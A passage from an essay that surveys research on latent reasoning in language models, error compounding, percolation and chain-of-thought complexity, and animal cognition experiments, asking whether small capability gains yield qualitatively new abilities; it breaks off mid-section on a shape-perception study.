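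Their own control experiments make that interpretation doubtful. A model that went through the same training stages without continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so the gradual removal of written steps accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The continuous thoughts mattered more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Coconut scored 34.1% and the version without them scored 21.6%. But the model that wrote out its steps did better than both, at 42.9%.

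Later studies intervened on the hidden states directly. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters each and swapped their intermediate steps between unrelated multiple-choice questions. Swapping written steps cut accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%, while swapping continuous thoughts never cut it by more than 3.4 percentage points. Many of the questions test knowledge rather than long reasoning, so the models may have had little need for intermediate steps, but they clearly relied on the written ones.

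*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) returned to ProsQA and removed the continuous thoughts from four models that had learned ordinary text before learning Coconut. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the hidden states at the first step, so the models were apparently finding it immediately and then copying it forward. Very small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles behaved differently. One with two layers scored 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its hidden states represented several possible next steps at once. The ability to consider alternatives together is therefore real, but so far it has appeared in tiny models with a vocabulary of 40 tokens.

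Pretraining may suppress a model's ability to keep several candidate words in play, since training to predict one next word does little to reward it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, a method that feeds a model a weighted blend of several candidate words. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with about 32 billion parameters, processed each blend almost exactly as it would have processed the most likely word alone. In another model, Pythia-1B, this tendency to settle on one word grew gradually during pretraining.

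Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that there is also a cost. Choosing a word discards small errors in the hidden state, much as an abacus bead is either up or down, whereas a slide rule passes every slight misreading on to the next calculation. If each step multiplies existing errors by L, their formula for the expected squared error after M steps, measured against that of a single step, is

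(1 − L<sup>2M</sup>) ÷ (1 − L<sup>2</sup>).

After 20 steps this is about 211 if L is 1.1, but only about 5 if L is 0.9, and it hardly grows after that. The damage therefore depends on L, a property of the network that training might change. Their proof that written steps are immune covers only errors too small to change the chosen word. The other half of their theory, that continuous thoughts explore better, rests partly on Hao and colleagues' ProsQA score, which a model without continuous thoughts nearly matched.

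Looped models run some of their layers several times before producing each token. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, found that a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. They also cite comparisons at equal training compute in which looped models did worse on tests of knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes scaling by adding loops as unreliable, although more loops should let a model think more about a hard problem.

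Even a model that could follow many paths at once would not pass the test on puzzles like ProsQA, because an ordinary search program can try the paths one after another in a fraction of a second. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the real benefit may be flexibility, since a hidden state can represent an intermediate result that no word expresses. That flexibility might pass the test, for much the same reason as Wolfram's unnamed concepts, but no experiment has yet shown a model using continuous thoughts to solve a kind of problem that it could not solve with written steps.

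### Copies that pool what they learn

A violinist can demonstrate and explain, but she cannot transfer her twenty years of practice to a pupil, who has to practise too. Wolfram doubts that even telepathy would help much, because the pattern of activity behind a thought differs from brain to brain. People have to put thoughts into a standard form, such as words, that another brain can interpret.

His argument depends on brains differing from one another, but copies of a neural network have identical parameters. A hidden state from one copy has exactly the same effect in another, so a continuous thought could in principle pass between copies as easily as it passes from one step to the next. Chau Pham and colleagues explored this kind of communication between models in 2023, as Hao and colleagues note. The Soft Thinking results are a reason for caution, since a message made of blended words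 may carry hardly more information than the most likely word alone.

Copies of a model already routinely share what they learn in training. When developers train a large model, many copies each process a different batch of text, and the system averages the resulting adjustments and applies that average to every copy. A thousand copies training for a month can thus each gain what amounts to a thousand months of reading. Human teams also divide up reading, but each member gets only a summary of what the others read.

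For most purposes, a machine with the combined expertise of many people is a faster and cheaper version of a university. It might have a qualitatively new ability if some problem required one mind with the practical experience of a hundred careers, because the relevant connections were too slight for any of a hundred specialists to think of mentioning. Medicine may contain problems like that, but it is hard to know because nobody has had such broad experience.

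### Inspecting and changing one's own mechanisms

Wolfram writes that conscious thought is a tiny fraction of what a brain does. People cannot inspect how they recognise a face, and they can change the mechanism only indirectly, through practice, drugs or surgery. A neural network's parameters, by contrast, are all stored in a file. Researchers can read the network's provisional prediction at each layer, alter a hidden state and see how that affects the answer. A model that could run programs and had access to its own file could use these methods on itself.

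Being able to see all of a model's internals doesn't guarantee understanding them, though, as research on Coconut shows. Hao and colleagues could see every number in their model, and they concluded that it was searching along several paths. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the same kind of model with the same method and had the same access, but they concluded that the continuous thoughts hardly mattered. They had to run an experiment to find this out. A model studying itself would face the same problem, with billions of parameters to interpret and no guarantee that its first theory was right.

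Self-inspection therefore looks like ordinary science on a subject that is unusually easy to study, and people can do the same science on the same machine. Schwethelm and colleagues, for example, found that one change to the connections between loops made each loop considerably more useful. But a system that could repeatedly improve its own design might eventually acquire other abilities, whether or not they are on this list. In Bostrom's terms, self-modification would extend a mind's indirect reach, though it would not itself be a new way to solve problems.

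### Learning without forgetting

People learn while thinking, an advantage over current language models, which Wolfram describes as learning first and thinking later. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly contrasts animals, which learn continuously, with a language model that starts each session from fixed parameters. Notes kept by a harness don't change those parameters. Further training does, but adjustments that teach the network something new can overwrite what it knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

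Machines that could keep learning would match people in one respect, which could matter a great deal commercially without producing any ability that humans lack. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that something may "click" once machines can do this, and they may still be right, since a system can fall short of people in one way and exceed them in others.

People forget and die, so each generation has to spend its first decades relearning what the previous one knew, and a mathematician may be nearly thirty before reaching the edge of a single field. Writing preserves results but not the trained judgement of whoever obtained them. If understanding some theory took 150 years of preparation, with each part making sense only to someone fluent in all the earlier parts, no human could learn it, and splitting it among a team would not help. A system that kept learning and forgot nothing could learn it,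 which would clearly count as a qualitatively new ability if such theories exist. Nobody can point to one, though, and teachers have often shortened the path to ideas that once took a career to master. Wolfram mentions universal computation, which came very late in human history and is now fairly easy to explain.

### What a human list leaves out

All six candidates start from human abilities and either enlarge something people have, such as memory or a vocabulary, or remove a nuisance such as forgetting. Karpathy describes the space of possible intelligences as large, with animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud within it, shaped by survival in a dangerous and social world. If that is right, a list written by humans will mostly describe abilities close to our own. An ape listing the abilities it lacked might ask for a better memory for fruit trees and a quicker eye for snakes,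 but it would not think to ask for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Some writers conclude that nobody could describe a truly new ability in advance.

If a larger capacity for information helped produce language, an ape that wished for a better memory would have named part of the cause without foreseeing language itself. Similarly, holding more variables in mind or learning for centuries might matter mainly because it leads to some further ability.

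## Mathematical models in which a small gain has a large effect

For a slightly better memory to lead to something as different from memory as language, small gains must sometimes have disproportionate effects. Several simple mathematical systems behave this way, and four plausibly describe parts of reasoning: how mistakes compound over many steps, how ideas lead to further ideas, how separate pieces of knowledge join up, and how a system becomes able to work through steps in order. The formulas show what follows if a mind has a particular structure, but they can't show that another threshold lies above language, because that depends on which structures real minds have.

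### Long chains of fallible steps

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of getting through n steps is p<sup>n</sup>. A small rise in p then makes a large difference to a long task:

| Accuracy per step | Steps before the chance of success falls to half | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 in 23,000 |
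| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a system gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. When p is close to 1 and s is one half, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. This is true whether the system starts at 99% or 99.99% accuracy per step, so the curve has no point where it suddenly steepens. An apparent jump comes from fixing the task length in advance. Someone who tested only 1,000-step tasks would see almost nothing but failure at 99% and mostly success at 99.99%. The same formula is central to a dispute about whether AI abilities emerge suddenly or only seem to because of how researchers score them.

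The rule depends on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state. The first is that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and each step is independent of the others. The second is that the system never corrects a mistake. They tested the first assumption with a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not cause errors. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

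All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. The models became less accurate as they went on, whereas people usually improve at a repetitive job.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns shown to the model. When they made every earlier answer correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell, and making the models bigger did not fix this. A likely explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text plausibly, and a text full of wrong sums is plausibly followed by another wrong sum. Reasoning models from one of the same families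 didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right rather than to match what came before, but they also did not see their earlier chains of thought, and Sinha and colleagues could not say which mattered more.

They also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the formula, these lengths imply accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per addition, so a test of single additions would hardly have separated the three models. These are rough estimates, since a reasoning model may catch some of its own mistakes.

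A small gain in reliability matters much less when mistakes can be caught as they occur. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and something reliably checks each step before the next begins, 1,000 steps take about 1,010 attempts. Greater reliability would save about ten attempts but make no new problems solvable. If mistakes show only at the end, however, a 10,000-step argument would succeed about once in 10<sup>44</sup> tries at 99% reliability, which makes retrying impractical. At 99.99%, it would succeed more than a third of the time. Here a modest gain does make new problems solvable, but they still consist entirely of steps the system could already do. Compounding is therefore better described as longer use of an existing ability than as a new kind of reasoning.

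### When each idea leads to more than one other

Now suppose that each idea leads, on average, to R further ideas, each of which leads to R more. Starting from one idea, the expected total is

1 + R + R<sup>2</sup> + R<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R),

provided that R is below 1. The total is 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Above 1 the sum has no limit. When R is 1.1, the hundredth round alone contains nearly 14,000 ideas.

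Unlike compounding reliability, a chain of ideas has a true threshold, because it changes from dying out to growing once each idea leads to more than one new idea on average. Nuclear fission has the same threshold for neutrons. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that individual neutrons don't hit the uranium any harder above the threshold than below it.

The formula can also be used to tell when R is nearing 1, since one divided by the total is 1 − R, which shrinks steadily to zero. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium, counting neutrons as the pile grew. They plotted a similar quantity against the pile's height and could predict roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. Nobody has a comparable instrument for ideas, and it is not obvious what one would count.

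Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, studied a threshold of this type in a simulated society. Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows over generations because each generation learns most of what the last one knew and adds to it. At each step of the simulation, the population invents a skill from scratch, combines two that it has, modifies one, or loses one. Only ten skills can be invented from scratch. They ran the simulation for 5,000 steps at a time and varied the probability of losing a skill from 0.2 to 0.7. Loss was their stand-in for inaccurate copying, since a skill that people copy badly soon disappears.

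When the probability of loss was above 0.5, populations sometimes had no culture. At 0.5 a little culture built up, and at 0.4 the number, complexity and usefulness of skills rose sharply. Lewis and Laland concluded that modest improvements in copying could be enough to start cumulative culture, without a major change in the brain. Loss alone accounted for 75% of the variation in their overall measure of culture. Combination accounted for 30% when they considered it separately, and invention from scratch had no significant effect.

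The jump occurs where combining and modifying skills can begin to add them faster than they are lost. Inventions run out after ten, so lasting growth has to come from these two processes. The sum of their probabilities divided by the probability of loss gives the number of new skills for each skill lost, which corresponds to R. Invention always took up at least 0.1 of the total probability, so with loss at 0.5 this ratio could not exceed 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. With loss at 0.4 it could reach 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25. Lewis and Laland plot two runs with loss at 0.4 that are consistent with this explanation. The number of skills levelled off in the run with a ratio of 0.75 and grew exponentially in the run with a ratio of 1.25, on a timescale where a larger culture has more events.

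The threshold is therefore a solid result about the model, but its location can't be applied to people or chimpanzees. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy. In simulations described in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, the threshold moved with the starting conditions. When social learning was already widespread, large brains and social learning evolved under many conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When most individuals began by learning alone, the more plausible case according to the paper, accuracy had to be nearly perfect. A population can thus be stuck below a threshold that it would have stayed above had it started there, and a small gain will not get it across.

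Laboratory studies have found effects in the direction the models predict. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which chains of participants passed on paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets, each person trying to improve on the previous person's work. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when participants could use teaching or language, but they could also accumulate when nobody understood why the better designs worked. The experiments don't locate a sharp threshold, and all the participants were humans, who already have cumulative culture.

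*If Anyone Builds It* applies the idea of feedback to AI systems that build better AI systems. The outcome depends on whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of research ability, the second adds 9, the third 8.1, and so on. The total gain would never exceed 100 points, however many rounds there were. If the second round instead added 11 points and the third 12.1, the total would grow without limit.

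In reality R would not stay constant. A fire burns through its fuel, and researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so R may start above 1 and fall below it. Growth also takes time, which a formula for the final total leaves out. But if R stays above 1 for long enough, a society can gain the ability to make things that no member could have invented alone, even if every member has the same sort of mind as before.

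### When separate pieces join up

A mind might already have all the knowledge it needs to solve a problem but be unable to get from one piece to another. Networks give a simple picture of this. Take a million points and link pairs of them at random. If each point has c links on average, the share S of points that belong to the largest connected part satisfies

S = 1 − e<sup>−cS</sup>.

The formula holds because a point lies outside the largest part only if none of its links lead to that part, which happens with probability e<sup>−cS</sup>. When c is below 1, the only solution is S = 0, so the largest part is a negligible share of a big network. When c is 1.1, S is about 18%, and when c is 1.5, it is about 58%.

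In a random network of a million points, raising the average number of links per point, c, from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the total from 450,000 links to 550,000. The largest connected part grows from well under 1% of the points to about 176,000 points. This growth is continuous, with the largest part containing only about 2% of the points when c is 1.01, but it begins abruptly when c passes 1.

The formula also describes ideas that lead to further ideas. If the number of successors each idea has is random, S is the probability that a line of ideas with R equal to c never dies out. At R = 1.1, about 82% of lines still die out, so most new ideas would fail even in a society above the threshold.

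Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, applied this kind of mathematics to what a neural network learns. Physicists use "percolation" for the sudden appearance of a large connected part. The researchers invented a language with a grammar and with rules about which words go together, so that a man can walk, for example, but a telephone cannot. The language had 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on sentences from this language. The network was mostly trained to produce sentences, but it also had to unscramble sentences and write ones that included given words.

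In the percolation model, things and properties are points, and a sentence that pairs a thing with a property adds a link between them. Suppose a learner has seen that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk. It has never seen a lawyer described as stoic, but a path runs from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic", so it can infer that "stoic lawyer" makes sense. If all it knows about telephones is that they ring, no path leads from "telephone" to "stoic", and thinking for longer would not help.

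With E things and K properties, a large connected part appears once the learner has seen about √(E × K) of the possible pairs. One class in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is √(90 × 1,800), or about 402 of the 162,000 possible pairs. A learner might therefore need to see only about a quarter of 1% of the pairs before it could, in principle, start filling in the rest.

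The network learned in stages. It produced grammatical sentences within about 100 rounds of training. At around 1,000 rounds, it went from almost no success to perfect accuracy at matching verbs with their subjects and objects, and soon afterwards it improved sharply at the other tasks. Much later, it began to get better at pairing things with descriptions. Its score reached 30–35%, whereas the researchers estimated that memorising the pairs it had seen would give at most 20%, so it had apparently learned something about the classes themselves.

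In the percolation model, the threshold depends on √K, so a language with four times as many properties should delay this last improvement by a factor of two. The results matched this prediction. But the ability to unscramble descriptive sentences appeared after a time proportional to K<sup>1.5</sup>, so four times as many properties would delay it by a factor of eight. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of things. The theory is therefore much better at predicting when the network learns the classes than when it can use them for a particular task, and an outsider would usually want to know the latter.

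The formulas also assume that links form at random. Real knowledge is grouped into subjects, and someone can know a lot of chemistry and a lot of law without connecting them. In a network like that, extra links within each subject don't join the two, but one link between them could double the size of the largest connected part. Wolfram's "grand analogies" between distant fields would be rare links of this kind.

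Joining up can produce a new ability in the sense that matters here, because a learner below the threshold cannot make up for missing links with more time. This does not depend on whether the change looks sudden. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, defines an emergent property as one that a whole has and its parts lack. He writes that nobody has established whether discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that emergence requires a new internal organisation but not an abrupt change. Compounding reliability can produce a very steep curve without any new organisation. Lubana and colleagues' network seems to have acquired a new organisation when it learned the classes, yet its score then rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training.

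### What writing down the steps makes possible

The clearest example of a small change that opens a new class of problems comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens of a text at the same time and passes its results to the next. A longer text means more work in each layer but not more layers. When the network has to answer immediately, it can therefore do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

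*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. A circuit can solve these problems with the same small number of layers however long the input is, using simple gates such as AND, OR and majority vote. The class even includes deciding whether a long string contains an even number of 1s, which a person would naturally do by going through the string in order. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers that store each number with a fixed number of digits are limited further, to problems that such circuits can solve without majority gates.

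Keeping track of five objects is probably outside TC<sup>0</sup>. Put five cups in a row, A B C D E, and follow a list of instructions:

1. Swap the first and third cups, which gives C B A D E.
2. Move the last cup to the front, which gives E C B A D.
3. Swap the second and fifth cups, which gives E D B A C.

A person who writes down the new row after each instruction can follow any number of instructions, because each step requires only the latest row and the next instruction. A chain of thought works the same way. The model can use all its layers again for each row it writes, so a list of 1,000 instructions gets 1,000 passes through the network.

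Without writing anything down, a network could still save time by merging instructions. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, so 1,000 instructions become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds there is one. But a million instructions take 20 rounds, and a long enough list will need more rounds than the network has layers. There are shortcuts for four cups that work for lists of any length, but none is known for five. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites a 1986 proof by David Barrington that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow slowly with the length of the input. A fixed-depth solution for five cups would therefore mean that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. With a chain of thought, a transformer needs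 only one or two layers to solve the five-cup problem.

The benefit of chain of thought depends on how many steps the model can write. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens), the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any machine with a fixed set of possible states, such as the 120 arrangements of five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) still gives this as the standard result. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses a slightly idealised transformer. They also credit Feng and colleagues with showing, earlier in 2023,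 that chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably could not solve without it.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result, that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Addition modulo a fixed number, which is easy to do in parallel, did not need many layers. The other three tasks were following a series of permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a circuit, all of which probably have to be done in order. On these, the networks needed a great many layers or failed altogether without a chain of thought, but with one they succeeded once they had a small minimum number of layers.

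These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they imply less about any particular model than they might seem to. Twenty rounds of merging would be enough for a million instructions, and large models have more than twenty layers. But the models that Sinha and colleagues tested fell far short of what their depth would allow. Without a chain of thought, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not reliably add more than six of the dictionary's numbers in one turn, although addition is easy to do in parallel. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. What a network could compute with ideal parameters is therefore a poor guide to what it learns in training.

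Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found that the same gap affects chains of thought. They studied which problems a transformer can learn from short examples and then solve at much greater lengths. For standard designs with a fixed vocabulary, this can be guaranteed only for problems within TC<sup>0</sup>, even if the model writes out its steps. Writing out steps does add power, but a model trained on short lists of shuffles may not be able to use that power on long ones.

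One obstacle is finding the latest entry about something in a long record that mentions it many times. Kraus and colleagues solved this by giving each position its own label, or signpost, and recording only changes. If a lamp is off at the start and the record shows it being switched on 41 times and off 40 times, it must now be on. The network can work this out by counting, without locating the last entry. With an unlimited supply of signposts, their idealised learner can imitate any computer on inputs longer than those in its training. In experiments, small transformers trained without these aids failed on longer problems, and adding the aids improved their results. The aids also helped existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The format of a model's notes apparently matters almost as much as being able to take notes at all.

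Writing down steps meets the test for a new kind of ability more clearly than compounding, growth or connection does. If the conjectures about complexity are right, no amount of training will let a transformer that has to answer at once solve the five-cup problem for every length, but the same transformer can solve it if it is allowed to write down steps. This kind of gain cannot be repeated indefinitely, because a system that can write as many steps as it needs is already a universal computer, like a person with pencil and paper, and more writing only gives it more time to compute.

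Complexity theorists have a candidate for a further class. A quantum computer could factor very large numbers in a reasonable time, which no known method allows an ordinary computer to do. But a modest gain would not be enough to reach this class, because it requires a physically different machine, which people could also use.

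## Experiments comparing people with other animals

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin described the difference between human and animal minds as "one of degree and not of kind". If he was right, language came from more of something that apes also have, which would make it the best-known case of a quantitative gain leading to a qualitatively new ability. If human ancestors instead acquired a mechanism that no other animal has, their history is much weaker evidence about what small gains can do.

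Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd*, quotes Darwin calling the difference between human and animal minds "enormous". Darwin still insisted on continuity because, according to *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate*, he held that natural selection could not have produced the human mind if it were discontinuous with animal minds. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, reject that inference. They agree that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, but argue that gradual biological change produced human minds that work differently from those of other animals in nearly every domain of thought.

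*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary on their paper, attributes the apparent gap between people and other animals to the extinction of every closely related hominid. Neanderthals might fill some of that gap if they could take the same tests. A wide gap between living species therefore can't show whether the difference is one of kind or degree, and the way animals respond to practice is more useful evidence. If the difference is one of kind, they should reach a limit that no training removes, whereas if it is one of degree, they should learn the task slowly or manage an easier version.

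### Relations between relations

A crow can see that one stone is bigger than another. Pre-school children can go further and understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, which requires comparing two relations whose members look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues' "relational reinterpretation hypothesis" is that only humans can systematically treat the relations they perceive as instances of more abstract ones, in which each thing has a role. In "John loves Mary", for example, the roles are lover and loved, so swapping the names changes the meaning. The researchers think this ability partly explains why only humans have language and ideas about hidden causes.

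Animals appear to compare relations in a standard test. The experimenter shows the animal a pair of identical objects, AA, and it has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a pair of different objects, CD. If it is first shown a pair of different objects, it has to choose another such pair. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed with larger sets. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

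Entropy is one measure of variety. A display of identical icons has an entropy of 0, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0. In a 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned to match arrays of 16 icons. Reducing the array to be matched to two icons made no significant difference to the people's performance. The baboons stayed accurate when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they differed, as expected if they were judging variety.

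Another group of baboons learned to indicate whether two objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and not food. Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair then asked them to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or neither was. The baboons needed an average of 14,576 further trials to get 80% right with new pairs, far more than an animal with a general idea of sameness should have needed.

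The best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy came from one chimpanzee, Sarah, in 1981. She reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also solved analogies between coloured shapes, but later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and pattern because both involved two features. Nobody has repeated the padlock result, and Sarah had handled the objects extensively beforehand.

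Results from hooded crows are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Olga Lazareva and colleagues trained eight crows on five coloured cards, rewarding A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then rewarded D over E many more times, so a crow that only followed past rewards should have preferred D to B. For half the crows, each card had a circle on its underside, visible only after the bird had chosen, and the circles got smaller from A to E. These crows chose B over D, while the others, whose circles were all the same size, chose at random or preferred D. Penn and colleagues concede that reward alone cannot explain this, but they argue that a crow could picture the cards in a row without understanding that the relation "bigger than" carries over from one pair to the next.

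Their alternative explanations are often convincing, and in the baboons' case an experiment directly supports one. But they also claim "compelling evidence of an absence" of higher-order relational thought in animals, which is much harder to establish. For example, seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature drink in a scale model, then looked for the real one in a full-sized space. Only two could find it using position alone, and they may have memorised which place went with which, because the four hiding places never moved. Their success is therefore inconclusive, and the experiment didn't test what they would have done if the places had moved.

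### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Most of these studies used a few animals and one task. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half on a wide range of tasks, and published the results in 2007. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or using a person's pointing to find something.

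The chimpanzees and children each got roughly two-thirds of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children got about three-quarters right and both kinds of ape about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills that let them learn from a culture, and that much of the rest follows from what they learn.

The main objection is that human experimenters did the pointing and demonstrating, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes from another. That difference matters more on a social task than on one about quantities. The children had also lived in families for more than two years and had begun to learn language.

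Even so, the result is hard to explain if people simply have more general ability, because that advantage should have appeared on the physical tasks too. One answer is that the advantage develops later. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, cite the view that an ape can do anything a human child can do until the child is about three. They also suggest that learning by watching is harder than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. In one study they describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages of a puzzle box from others, but only children aged three to four imitated the solution to the third stage.

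### Brackets inside brackets

Recursion means putting a structure inside another of the same kind, like the clause "the cat chased" inside "The mouse the cat chased ran". Noam Chomsky and other linguists have proposed it as the feature that separates human language from animal communication. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, devised a test for recursion that needs no words.

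Subjects saw four brackets in random places and had to touch them in a particular order. They first learned two sequences, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The researchers then showed ( ) and [ ] together for the first time and accepted any order, to test what the subjects had learned. A subject who had grasped the nesting would produce ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ], while one who had learned only that opening brackets come early and closing brackets late would produce crossed orders, such as ( [ ) ], as often as nested ones. Touching the brackets at random gives a nested order 2 times in 24, or about 8%.

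Ten American adults, 37 Tsimane' adults and 50 American children aged three to five preferred nesting. Three rhesus macaques did not, although they remembered the training lists better than the children did. The researchers then taught the macaques two more lists and tested them again. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, repeated the first experiment with two carrion crows. The crows nested more often than they crossed, without being taught any extra lists.

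| Subjects | Nested orders | Crossed orders |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 224 of 240 (93%) | 16 at most |
| Tsimane' adults | 157 of 251 (63%) | 56 |
| American children | 217 of 500 (43%) | 84 |
| Macaques, first test | 47 of 180 (26%) | 50 |
| Macaques, after two more lists | 49 of 200 (25%) | 19 |
| Crows, first test | 80 of 212 (38%) | 38 |

After the extra training, the three macaques crossed the pairs much less often but did not nest them more often. Horatio and Beyoncé now favoured nesting, while Coltrane mostly put the pairs side by side. In a further test with 30 lists of brackets they had never seen, only Beyoncé clearly preferred nesting, with 34 nested orders to 16 crossed. Ferrigno and colleagues offer her as proof that a monkey can use nested structure, and one animal is enough to show this if she was really using it.

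She may not have been. Arnaud Rey, a psychologist who studies learning in baboons, told Scientific American that associative learning, or forming links between things that occur together, can probably explain this ability even in humans. A subject can produce ( [ ] ) without any idea of nesting. It touches the two opening brackets first because opening brackets came early in training. After touching [, it touches ] because ] always followed [ in training, and then only ) is left. Chomsky also doubted that either study showed recursion in animals, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

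To address this objection, Liao and colleagues trained their crows on two lists of three pairs, then mixed pairs from both. Some mixed lists combined two outer pairs and a middle pair, so no closing bracket had directly followed its opening bracket in training. The shortcut gives no clear answer for such a mixture. Across all the mixed lists, the crows nested the pairs in 579 of 1,343 trials (43%), compared with less than 1% expected by chance. When a mixed list included pairs that had held the same position in training, they still did so in 266 of 863 trials (31%). More than half of all their responses fit none of the patterns the researchers had defined, but the crows were clearly doing something beyond the simplest version of the shortcut.

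A crow that learned to nest two pairs and then nested three without further training would come closest to showing recursion as it occurs in language. Liao and colleagues did not test for this, because even children struggle to extend a pattern to a greater depth. They trained the birds at each depth before testing them there. The experiments therefore show that two crows could apply a nested pattern to new combinations, but not that the crows had a rule they could extend to greater depths.

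At least one ability that language depends on seems to be very old. TheScienceBreaker describes a study that tested whether monkeys, apes and humans could connect sounds separated by other sounds, as listeners do when they connect "mouse" with "ran" across the words between them. According to its account, this ability arose at least 50 million years ago, before the ancestors of marmosets and chimpanzees separated.

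### Squares and irregular shapes

In a 2021 study, Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues looked for a difference between people and baboons using four-sided shapes, which are much simpler than sentences. Participants saw six shapes and had to pick the odd one out. Five were the same shape at different sizes and angles, and the sixth was that shape with one corner moved by a fixed distance.

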